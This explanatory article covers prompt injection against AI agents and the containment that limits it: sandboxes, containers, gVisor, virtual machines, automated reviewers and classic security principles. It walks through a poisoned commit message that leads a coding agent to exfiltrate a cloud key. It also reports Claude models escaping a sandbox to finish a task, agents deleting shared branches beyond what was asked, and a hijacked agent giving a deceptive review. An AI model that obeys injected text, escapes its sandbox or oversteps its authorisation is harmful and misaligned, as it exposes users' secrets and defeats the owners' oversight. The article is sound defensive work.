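# Sandboxing and containment of AI agents against prompt injection

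## How injected text comes to control an agent's tools

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. Prompt injection, which the software developer Simon Willison named in 2022, is text that an attacker writes and the model treats as instructions. It makes a chatbot write something it should not, but it can make an agent delete a database record, send an email or move money. An agent that acts on an attacker's instructions in this way is a hijacked agent.

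Developers can train a model to follow fewer injected instructions. They can also contain the agent, which means enforcing limits outside the model on what the agent can reach or do, whatever text it has read. The best-known such limit is a sandbox, an execution environment that restricts the files, network and system functions available to the code inside it. Agents need these limits because of how they take in text, even though a model could in principle ignore an attacker's instructions.

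### The loop and its single stream of text

A language model only produces text, and the program around it turns some of that text into actions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks this cycle into six steps. The program assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It may add documents from a search index, and the model may write out some reasoning. The model then writes a tool call containing a tool's name and parameters. The program executes the call, appends the result to the earlier text, and sends it all back to the model, which writes another call or a final answer.

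The program executes a call if it is well formed. The call does not record which sentence of the prompt led the model to write it, so a call that serves the user's request looks the same as one caused by instructions on a stranger's web page.

Conventional software can receive different kinds of input through separate channels, but an agent keeps everything in one context, the running text that the model receives at each turn. Markers divide the system prompt, the user's request and the tool results, but these markers are also text, and the model processes everything as one sequence. Wang and colleagues class the system prompt and user's request as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents and training data as something in between, but the context does not enforce these distinctions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, similarly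 states that current models do not reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted text.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a database problem that programmers have solved. In SQL injection, a website builds a database query by joining a fixed command to whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types a fragment of query language instead of a name can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database parses the command before inserting the visitor's text, which can then only be a value. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) stress in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this defence doesn't have to recognise malicious input. It relies on a grammar that lets a parser distinguish commands from values. Natural language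 has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably gets models to separate instructions from data.

Even if a model could label every word with its origin, it could not simply ignore instructions from outside sources. A coding agent often has to act on text it finds, such as the build instructions in a project's README file or a setting in a configuration file. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks. They found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress this text, but do poorly when the task requires the agent to use it. Parameterised queries don't face this trade-off because the data they handle, such as a customer's surname, never needs to be a command.

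### One patch, from request to theft

For example, a developer might run a coding agent on her laptop to review patches that outsiders send to her company's open-source project. The agent has four tools: a shell, a file editor, a version-control tool that fetches patches and their commit messages, and a tool that posts review comments. It runs under her user account, so it can read the project's files and everything else in her home directory, including a cloud access key to the company's production storage. It also has a repository token, which it uses to post comments but which also allows it to push code. The laptop can contact any address on the internet, although the job needs only three: the model provider's interface, the repository host, and the package registry from which the tests download libraries. The agent runs without a sandbox, and the developer has turned off the prompts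 asking her to approve each command.

She asks the agent to review a new patch, run the tests and post a comment. The model writes a call to the version-control tool, and the program returns the changed lines and the commit message. The message describes a small bug fix, but further down it contains a request to send the contents of the cloud credentials file to an outside address, worded as a routine part of the project's checks. The program appends the changed lines and the full message to the context.

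On the next turn, the model may treat that passage as material under review, in which case it will probably mention the passage in the comment and the attack ends there. Or it may treat the passage as an instruction and write a shell call that reads the file. The operating system allows this because the developer's account owns both the process and the file. The cloud key is now in the context. Another shell call sends it to the attacker's server, and no rule on the laptop forbids the connection. The agent then runs the tests and posts a sensible review.

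The theft is hard to notice later because every component worked as designed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes in *How we contain Claude across products* that the log of such an incident shows only a successful, authorised call. Vetting the tools would not have helped much. Anthropic describes a connector to the code host GitHub that passes its malware checks but still loads a poisoned README into the model's context, because an audit of the connector does not cover the data it fetches. The patch also carries a more conventional risk, since its code runs on the laptop when the agent runs the tests, whether or not the commit message influences the model.

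### Direct and indirect injection

The commit message is an indirect injection because it arrives in content that the agent reads while working. A direct injection arrives in the user's own turn. The term "direct injection" covers two rather different situations, with very different published rates.

In a direct attack, the user is the attacker and tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI tests for this with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in these tests, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones.

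In the other case, the user is the victim. During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic phished a colleague into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like ordinary task instructions. The setup steps included a request to read cloud credentials and send them out. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. According to Anthropic, its model-level defences use the user's intent as their reference point, so there was no deviation to detect when the user had typed the request. The company adds that a human contractor would have done the same.

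### What the attacker can do

Research on these defences has come to assume a fairly strong attacker, which Narisetty and colleagues define explicitly. The attacker controls at least one source of untrusted content and knows how the system works, including its defences. The attacker can also retry, refining the text each time, but cannot alter the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or the software that enforces limits on the agent.

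In the patch review, the attacker is an outsider who can submit patches under any number of names and rehearse on their own copy of the agent, but has no login on the developer's laptop. For widely sold products, it is realistic to assume that attackers know the defences, and this knowledge changes results a great deal. Adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence, broke twelve published defences, most of which had shown near-zero attack success in their original evaluations.

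The attacker model leaves out malicious users and AI models that overstep without an attacker. Anthropic lists both as risks alongside external attack. A limit on what an agent can reach applies to all three risks because it does not depend on why the agent misbehaved.

### How often current models follow injected instructions

Much of the research on defences uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a chat system, a bank and a travel service, all with working tools. Its 97 user tasks are errands such as paying a bill or arranging a meeting. Separate injection tasks define the attacker's goals, such as a transfer to the attacker's account, and the benchmark plants the attacker's text in data that the agent will encounter during the errand. Pairing errands with attacker goals in the same setting gives 629 security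 cases. Code then checks the state of the simulated environment to see whether the agent finished the errand and whether the attacker succeeded. Each defence gets a utility score and an attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal), so a defence that blocks attacks by also blocking errands scores low on utility. Narisetty and colleagues caution that the standard injections are a fixed set older than the defences under test, so a low attack success rate shows resistance only to known attacks.

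Early agents did badly on tests of this sort. Syed and colleagues describe a 1,054-case benchmark by Zhan and colleagues in which an agent built on GPT-4 followed the injection about one time in four. Newer models do far better. Most of the recent figures come from tests by the security firm Gray Swan, which model developers report in their system cards (the safety documents they publish with a model). The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the older results. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives newer ones, quoting Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives those for OpenAI's flagship.

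| Model | Gray Swan test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% within 100 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect injection, Anthropic's results | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection, Anthropic's results | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
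| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection, Anthropic's results | | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection, OpenAI's results | | 27.0% within 15 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection, OpenAI's results | | 8.5% within 15 | OpenAI |

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. In OpenAI's own automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

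The table cannot be used to rank models across companies. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's, both within 15 attempts, so the attacks or the set-ups must differ. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service, Anthropic's version has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, and Anthropic helped develop it after Claude models had nearly saturated the older benchmark. The Opus 4.5 row is also a little uncertain, because Narisetty and colleagues attribute the same three numbers to a different Gray Swan test, which covers only coding.

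The assumed attacker can retry, so the risk depends on how quickly the chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 4.5, with *p* at 4.7%, that formula predicts about 99% after 100 attempts, but the measured rate is 63%. For Opus 5, it predicts 3.0% after 15 attempts, and the measured rate is 2.0%. The most likely reason for the gap is that the published rate is an average over scenarios, and attacks succeed quickly in some but keep failing in others. Retrying therefore helps an attacker somewhat less against the average deployment than the formula predicts, but in a deployment that resembles one of the weak scenarios, repeated attempts succeed much faster than the average suggests.

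The success rate of injection attacks depends as much on the setting as on the model. On the indirect-injection benchmark, which uses a prepared collection of attacks, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. In a coding environment, Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks to the target, succeeded against the same model in 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards, VentureBeat reports. The coding figures are the closest match to the patch review. In a browser, the rate without safeguards was 31%, according to VentureBeat's headline. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a large improvement, though zero successes in 129 independent trials would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

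All of these numbers describe attempts in a test environment. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's figures are not the probability of a breach in production, which also depends on how many attackers try and what a hijacked agent can access.

### Lowering the chance and limiting the damage

Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the potential damage has grown because companies give agents more access as they become more useful. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Practitioners call this potential damage the blast radius. A plainer name is reachable damage, meaning the harm a hijacked agent can do with the access it has.

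A better model reduces the chance that an attack succeeds, while a tighter boundary limits the damage if it does. Suppose the 2.09% rate carried over to the developer's laptop. An attacker who submitted fifty poisoned patches could then expect about one hijacking, which would expose the key to the company's production storage. With a model ten times as resistant, the attacker would need about five hundred patches to expect one hijacking, but it would expose the same key. If the developer instead moved the key to a machine the agent cannot reach, about one patch in fifty would still hijack the agent, but the agent would have no cloud key to send.

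## What containment buys and what it assumes

The developer who reviews patches with an agent can reduce her expected losses by using a more resistant model, a tighter boundary or both. A formula shows how the two combine.

Suppose attackers make *n* attempts on an agent, and each attempt has a chance *p* of hijacking it. A hijacked agent has a chance *e* of getting past the boundary around it. If it stays inside, it can do damage *D_in* with the access its owner gave it. If it gets out, it can do damage *D_out*. The expected loss is

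*n* × *p* × [(1 − *e*) × *D_in* + *e* × *D_out*]

Multiplying *n* by *p* gives the expected number of hijackings, and the bracketed term is the average harm from each one. Better training and filters for injected text lower *p*, while containment lowers the average harm.

### A worked example

In this invented example, attackers make 10,000 attempts and one in a thousand succeeds, so there are ten hijackings. A hijacked agent does 10 units of damage inside the boundary and 1,000 outside it. Without containment, nothing keeps the agent inside the boundary, so *e* is 1.

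| Boundary | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (*e* = 1) | 10 × 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Fails once in 100 hijackings (*e* = 0.01) | 10 × (9.9 + 10) | 199 |
| Never fails (*e* = 0) | 10 × 10 | 100 |

A boundary that fails once in a hundred hijackings cuts the loss about fiftyfold. To get the same reduction by improving the model alone, its developer would have to lower *p* from one in a thousand to about one in fifty thousand.

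In the last row, which matters most for design, a perfect boundary still leaves a loss of 100 because the hijacked agent can misuse whatever access its owner permits. A stronger sandbox cannot reduce that loss. In the middle row, escapes and permitted access contribute almost equally (10 and 9.9 per hijacking). Once *e* falls below about 1%, most of the remaining loss comes from permitted access, so the owner gains more by trimming permissions than by strengthening the sandbox.

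On the developer's laptop, a sandbox might expose only the project folder and the three network destinations that the job needs. This keeps the cloud key out of the agent's reach, but the agent still needs the repository token to post comments, and the same token can push code to the company's project. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written by Ross McKerchar for the security company Sophos, argues that sandboxing doesn't protect against abuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs for its job. The developer can reduce the remaining risk by issuing a token that can only comment. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, similarly lets users give it read-only access to a folder, or write access without permission to delete.

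Anthropic overstated the protection in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, when it wrote that sandboxing leaves even a successful injection "fully isolated". In its product documentation, Anthropic now warns that any set-up with network access can still leak data the agent can read, and that an agent with a writable project folder can still alter the code in it.

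The formula simplifies in three ways that affect how far to trust it. It adds up damage, although an attacker who steals the same key ten times does little more harm than one who steals it once. It treats *e* as a fixed number, although an attacker skilled enough to get past the model may also be better than average at getting past the boundary. And it holds *D_in* constant, although owners tend to grant more access once they feel protected. Anthropic provides a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended. If a perfect boundary encouraged the owner in the example to grant access worth 100 units instead of 10, the expected loss would rise from 100 to 1,000.

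### When hijacking is almost certain

The example's *p* is close to the single-attempt rate Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4.7 on a Gray Swan benchmark. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, *p* was close to 1, since Claude Code sent out the cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. With the example's invented damage figures, one such attempt would cause an average of 960 units of damage without containment and about 19 behind the boundary that fails once in a hundred times.

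The model-level defences had nothing to detect, because the request came from the user. An approval prompt would not have helped either, since it would have gone to the employee who had just agreed to run the attacker's instructions.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access work in this situation. If the sandbox blocks access to the credentials folder, the agent can't read it. If the sandbox blocks unknown destinations, the upload fails even if the agent has the file.

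Either limit would have stopped that theft, but a sandbox needs both. With file limits alone, an agent could still send out anything it was allowed to read, such as the company's source code. Anthropic argues that a hijacked agent could easily escape a sandbox that had only network limits and regain network access. An agent that can change any file on a machine can change the programs and settings that other software relies on.

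After the exercise, the team posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team then added a marker string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt. An attack prompt can therefore reach new agents without an attacker sending it to them.

### Less dependence on human approval

Containment has a second benefit, which the formula leaves out. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely and asked the user to approve every write, shell command and network request. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, or 97% according to a more recent figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

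Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows that they are willing to refuse when they look closely. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, so many users have also stopped reviewing commands at all.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks with the agent. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own machines or code, so a developer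 with something to lose might do better. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat routine approval as a strong defence.

A sandbox reduces the number of these decisions. Claude Code can read files, write to the project folder and run commands inside it without asking, but has no network access by default. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut permission prompts by 84%, though that figure doesn't measure how many attacks were stopped. Fewer prompts may keep people more alert, but even when the testers were fresh, they missed about five in six dangerous commands. The larger benefit is that the sandbox limits the damage a bad command can do, so many commands no longer depend on someone making the right call.

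### Replacing the human approver with a model

Anthropic has also automated approvals in what it calls auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous or unauthorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Text injected into a web page therefore cannot reach the reviewer directly, and a hijacked agent cannot use its explanations to influence the decision. A separate detector scans tool results and adds a warning when they appear to contain an injection attempt.

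Anthropic ran or commissioned all the tests of this system, and they measure different things.

| What the reviewer faced | Share it missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions by Claude | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration (sending data to someone who should not have it) | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, before hardening | 12% |
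| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after hardening | 7% |

The 17% figure, which has circulated most widely, is the rate at which the reviewer missed overeager actions, not prompt injections. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised, for example by deleting branches on a shared server when asked to tidy up. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. The sample is also small, and nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

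For injection, the closest evidence comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to run 72 indirect-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts against each of three recent Claude models in auto mode succeeded. Auto mode's reviewer accounts for little of this result, because with permission checks off and no additional safeguards, the average success rate against those models was already only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with its own automatic reviewer, and 19.03% of the time with full access. The attacks had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who adapted them to the newer Claude models might do better.

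In the tester experiment, the automated reviewer far outperformed human review. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. Data from real use also favor automated review. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

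The reviewer still relies on judgement, and some dangerous actions get through. Anthropic has since added a rule against sending secrets to outside services, even at the user's request. The rule might have stopped the phishing attack, but a model has to recognise the transfer before it can apply the rule. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

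### Five assumptions with a long history

A boundary avoids this dependence on judgement only if it works as its designers intend. The conditions for that were studied long before language models existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the US Air Force's need to let people with different security clearances share one computer, when any of them might be hostile. Keeping outsiders off the machine could not help, because the hostile user already had a legitimate account and could run programs on it. A hijacked agent is in much the same position, because it already has legitimate access to the system it runs on.

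Anderson's solution was the reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what the user is allowed to do. Nobody must be able to tamper with it, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell computer of the time did not meet these requirements. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that restriction suspended. The operating system itself was too large to serve as the monitor, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify.

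Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles that are still standard teaching material. Levchenko (2017) reprints them for a university course in *Principles*. Several of these principles underlie the five assumptions behind agent containment.

1. The boundary checks every path. Saltzer and Schroeder called this complete mediation, and they included start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. Claude Code fell short on start-up. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, the program loaded a project's settings before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so a hostile project could run its own code. Coverage can also be partial by design. In one of the set-ups that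 Anthropic documents, the agent's file tools and outside connectors still run directly on the host.

2. The enforcement is beyond the agent's reach. This is Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor. It fails if the agent can edit the sandbox's settings, exploit a flaw in the software that isolates it, or get a tired user to approve a command outside the sandbox. An attacker need not be involved: Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

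3. Attackers cannot turn permitted destinations and credentials to their own use. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word confinement for letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. An egress allowlist, which lists the only network destinations a sandbox may contact, tries to achieve this. But an attacker may have an account at a permitted destination too, and Claude Cowork once leaked files in this way.

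4. Nothing outside the boundary trusts what the agent writes. Anderson observed that if some programs are exempt from the monitor's checks, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. A build server that runs the agent's code without isolation is in that position. So is a memory file that the agent writes today and loads as trusted context tomorrow, or a second agent that follows the first one's messages. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, identify this last case as the basic failure between cooperating agents.

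5. Permitted actions are harmless in an attacker's hands. This is seldom completely true, and the amount by which it is false is the floor in the formula. The relevant principle is least privilege: every program should run with only the access its job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Separation of privilege helps too, by requiring two independent keys for one action. If the agent can propose a change but only a person can merge it, an attacker has to deceive both.

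Two further principles concern how designers build the boundary. Fail-safe defaults mean that a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a mistake in a rule that grants access usually stops legitimate work, so someone reports it, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access lets the wrong request through and nobody may notice. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small, because ordinary use does not reveal security flaws and people have to find them by inspection. Anthropic's experience fits this advice, since its widely used isolation software held up while a network proxy it had written itself failed.

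The older work applies less well to identity. Anderson's monitor grants a program the rights of the user it runs for. A hijacked agent still runs for a legitimate user, so even a monitor that works perfectly will let it do anything that user may do. The text that caused the request came from someone with no rights, but the monitor has no record of that. One remedy is to give the agent its own, narrower rights. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's protected store, and the virtual machine (an isolated machine with its own operating-system kernel) receives a limited token for each session. Anthropic regards it as unsettled whether agents in general should inherit a user's permissions or have an identity of their own.

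*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the 1975 list to agents more systematically. In its proposed design, one long-lived agent keeps the user's personal data and never deals with outsiders. Separate agents carry out individual tasks with the minimum data needed, and the system discards them afterwards. The paper also invokes psychological acceptability, the principle that a protection should not make ordinary work much harder, because people switch off protections that do. The approval figures support this. To spare users from writing rules by hand, the design learns its data-sharing policy from experience and stores it as prompts. But a model that interprets a prompt is closer to Anthropic's automated reviewer than to Anderson's monitor. Only the firewall on outside messages applies fixed rules.

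### What containment leaves untouched

Even if all of a sandbox's technical limits work, the user's prompts and the files the agent reads still go to the company that runs the model, as Anthropic notes in its documentation. An organisation that cannot let certain files leave its premises has to keep them away from the agent or run the model on its own machines.

A hijacked agent can also give its user a false answer. Suppose the commit message in the patch review persuades the agent that a dangerous change is a routine fix and that it should recommend merging it, rather than asking for credentials. The agent reads only the project folder, contacts only permitted destinations and posts its comment with a token issued for that purpose, so the limits on files and the network don't block any of its actions. If the developer believes the review and merges the patch, the flaw reaches everyone who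 installs the company's software.

In the formula, this counts as damage inside the boundary, although most of it happens far from the laptop. The same applies to an agent that misreports what a contract says or recommends a fraudulent supplier. A sandbox controls what a program can reach but cannot check whether a sentence is true. The developer would have to read the patch herself to catch the bad review, or get a second opinion from someone who has not relied on the commit message.

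## Separating the agent's code and files from the host machine

When the hijacked agent in the patch review tries to read the developer's cloud key, some software must either allow or block the read. Isolation methods differ mainly in which software does this, and therefore in how much code must be free of flaws for the block to hold. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) divides current methods into mechanisms in the host's own kernel, runtimes that work as ordinary programs, and hypervisors. The usual choices for agents, roughly from weakest to strongest, are process sandboxes, containers, gVisor, and virtual machines.

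### How a program opens a file

A program can read a disk only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the processor and memory. A request to the kernel is called a system call. To open a file, the program places the file's path in memory and hands control to the kernel. The kernel follows the path from folder to folder, finds the file and compares its permissions with the account the program runs under. It then returns either an error or a handle, a number that the program uses for later reads and writes.

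On the developer's laptop, the hijacked agent passes this check because it runs under her account. An isolation method either adds a check to the sequence or moves the sequence somewhere else. It can fail if its rules allow too much or if the code that enforces them has a flaw. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, far more than the operating system Anderson thought too big to verify, although any one machine uses only part of the kernel's code.

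### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs the agent's code as an ordinary program on the host but adds rules to the kernel's checks. macOS has a built-in process sandbox called Seatbelt. The program that starts the agent attaches a list of rules to the new process, and the kernel checks the list whenever the process tries to open a file or a network connection. The process cannot remove the list, and any program it starts inherits the same rules.

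Developers combine several Linux mechanisms. Landlock lets a process permanently give up access to everything except the folders on a list. Seccomp lets a process give up certain system calls. A seccomp filter can refuse all attempts to create a network connection, for example, but it cannot allow one file and refuse another, because it receives only the memory address of the path, not the path itself. Bubblewrap builds a private view of the file system from chosen folders and starts the program inside it. If the credentials folder is not in that view, the kernel reports that no such file exists.

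OpenShell, Nvidia's runtime for agents, combines Landlock and seccomp. According to Abdollahi and colleagues, a small process starts the agent and uses Landlock to limit which file paths the agent can access. The same process uses seccomp to intercept every network call and passes it to a supervisor outside the sandbox, which applies the user's policy.

Process sandboxes start almost instantly and let an agent use the tools already installed on the machine. But their security depends on all the host kernel code that the sandboxed program can still call. Seatbelt, Landlock and seccomp are parts of the kernel, so an attacker who gains control of the kernel through a flaw elsewhere in it can bypass them all. Blocking system calls reduces the exposed code, but a coding agent that compiles and tests software needs many of them.

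Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code allows reads by default, so the hijacked agent could still read the cloud key, and only the block on network access would stop it from sending the key out. To stop the agent from reading the key, a developer has to explicitly block access to the folder that contains it.

### Containers

A container uses Linux features called namespaces to give a group of processes its own file tree, process list and network interfaces. Bubblewrap uses namespaces too, so a container is not a fundamentally stronger barrier than a well-built process sandbox. In practice, a container differs by starting from a prepared image that holds its own tools and libraries. When code inside the container opens a file, the host's kernel looks up the path in the container's tree, which doesn't include the developer's home directory unless someone has attached it.

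Containers depend on the same kernel as process sandboxes. They also depend on a runtime, such as Docker's, which sets up containers and usually has administrator rights on the host. Larger installations add an orchestrator, such as Kubernetes, which starts containers across many machines. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that catalogued more than 200 weaknesses across these components.

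Many escapes need no flaw in the code. If an administrator gives a container full privileges, or lets it send commands to the runtime, a program inside can access the host's files through functions that work as documented. People often choose such settings for convenience during development. According to Marchand and colleagues, much open-source agent software relies on standard Docker isolation, while the largest hosting providers typically use gVisor or microVMs.

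### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the sandboxed code and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that implements most of Linux's system calls itself. When the agent's code opens a file, gVisor intercepts the call and looks up the path in a file tree that it maintains. The host's kernel receives only gVisor's own requests, and a seccomp filter restricts these to a short list.

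An attacker who finds a flaw in gVisor therefore gains control of a program with few rights, and usually needs a second flaw in the small part of the host's kernel that this program can reach to break out to the host. Abdollahi and colleagues point to published research on weaknesses in gVisor's network code. Passing system calls through gVisor also slows down programs that make many of them, and software fails if it needs a Linux feature that gVisor lacks.

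### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles requests to open files and looks for the files on a virtual disk. The hypervisor uses processor features to keep the guest's memory separate from the host's.

The host takes part only when the guest needs a device, such as a disk or network card. In a common arrangement that Abdollahi and colleagues describe, the guest writes a request into memory it shares with the host and sends a signal. A program on the host reads the request, performs it and puts the result in the same memory. Even an attacker who has taken over the guest kernel can affect the host only through these requests and the hypervisor's small interface.

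A virtual machine's boundary depends on the hypervisor, the programs that imitate devices, every library those programs use, and the processor. This is much less code than a whole operating system, but it can still be a lot. On Linux, the hypervisor KVM is part of the host's kernel, and a large program called QEMU usually imitates the devices. Firecracker, Amazon's microVM system for its cloud services, offers only a handful of devices to reduce the code an attacker can reach. Virtual machines take longer to start than containers and use more memory.

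### Folders that cross the boundary

Blocking an agent's access to the user's files protects them, but the agent is then of little use for working on them. Most designs therefore mount a folder from the host, which makes it visible inside the sandbox. The agent can do whatever the mount allows with the files in that folder, however strong the sandbox's isolation is.

The three modes in Anthropic's Claude Cowork protect against different kinds of harm. A read-only mount prevents the agent from changing the files, but the agent can still copy them into anything it sends. A read-write mount also lets the agent damage them. The third mode allows writing but blocks deletion, which guards against the loss of whole files. Backups are still needed, because a program that can write to a file can generally replace its contents. In the patch review, the developer could mount her project read-only and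 run the tests on a temporary copy inside the sandbox.

Symbolic links complicate the rules for mounted folders. A symbolic link is a small file that contains the path of another file or folder, and a program that opens the link gets whatever it points to. If a host program checks that a requested path lies inside the permitted folder before it follows links, a link inside the folder can lead it to a file outside. Anthropic therefore warns developers to resolve every link first and then check the resulting path. Even then, someone could replace an ordinary file with a link after the check but before the program opens the file. A safer design ties the permission to the opened file. Airlock, a system built by Abdollahi and colleagues, determines a file's access rights when it opens the file and stores them with the handle.

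### Three products, three boundaries

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation in each of its three main agent products, partly because their users differ in how well they can judge a shell command.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's code runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's machine | The user's machine |
| Isolation | gVisor container | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Virtual machine |
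| Access to files on the user's machine | None | Can read files and write to the project folder | The chosen workspace and a Claude settings folder |
| Relies on the user to judge commands | No | Yes | No |

In claude.ai, the container's files last for one session. The isolation mainly protects Anthropic's systems, and its customers from one another. Claude Code's users are mostly developers who want the agent to work directly on their machines. In Claude Code, a process with the user's full rights runs outside the sandbox and decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user clicking to approve can get that process to run a command without the sandbox.

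Many of Cowork's users cannot read shell commands, so its designers wanted a boundary with no exceptions. The first version put everything in the virtual machine, including the program that runs the agent's loop. No component outside the virtual machine was allowed to run a command unsandboxed. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the loop onto the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails to start, the loop can still respond to the user and help diagnose the fault.

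Anthropic says this barely affected security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the agent's code can reach. That is a good argument about the code, but it doesn't cover the loop, which now processes untrusted text on the host. A flaw in how the loop handles a tool result could give an attacker a foothold on the host, whereas before the attacker would still have been inside the virtual machine. The change makes the product more reliable but gives up some protection against that kind of flaw.

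Anthropic lists six containment mechanisms for Cowork, which runs the agent in a virtual machine. Only two operate outside the guest kernel, and these would still work if an attacker gained full control of the guest. The company deliberately kept the other four simple because the outer two provide most of the protection.

### What security teams can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to watch programs and files for signs of an attack. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software could not monitor the agent's activity, because the agent runs in a virtual machine that appears on the host as one opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

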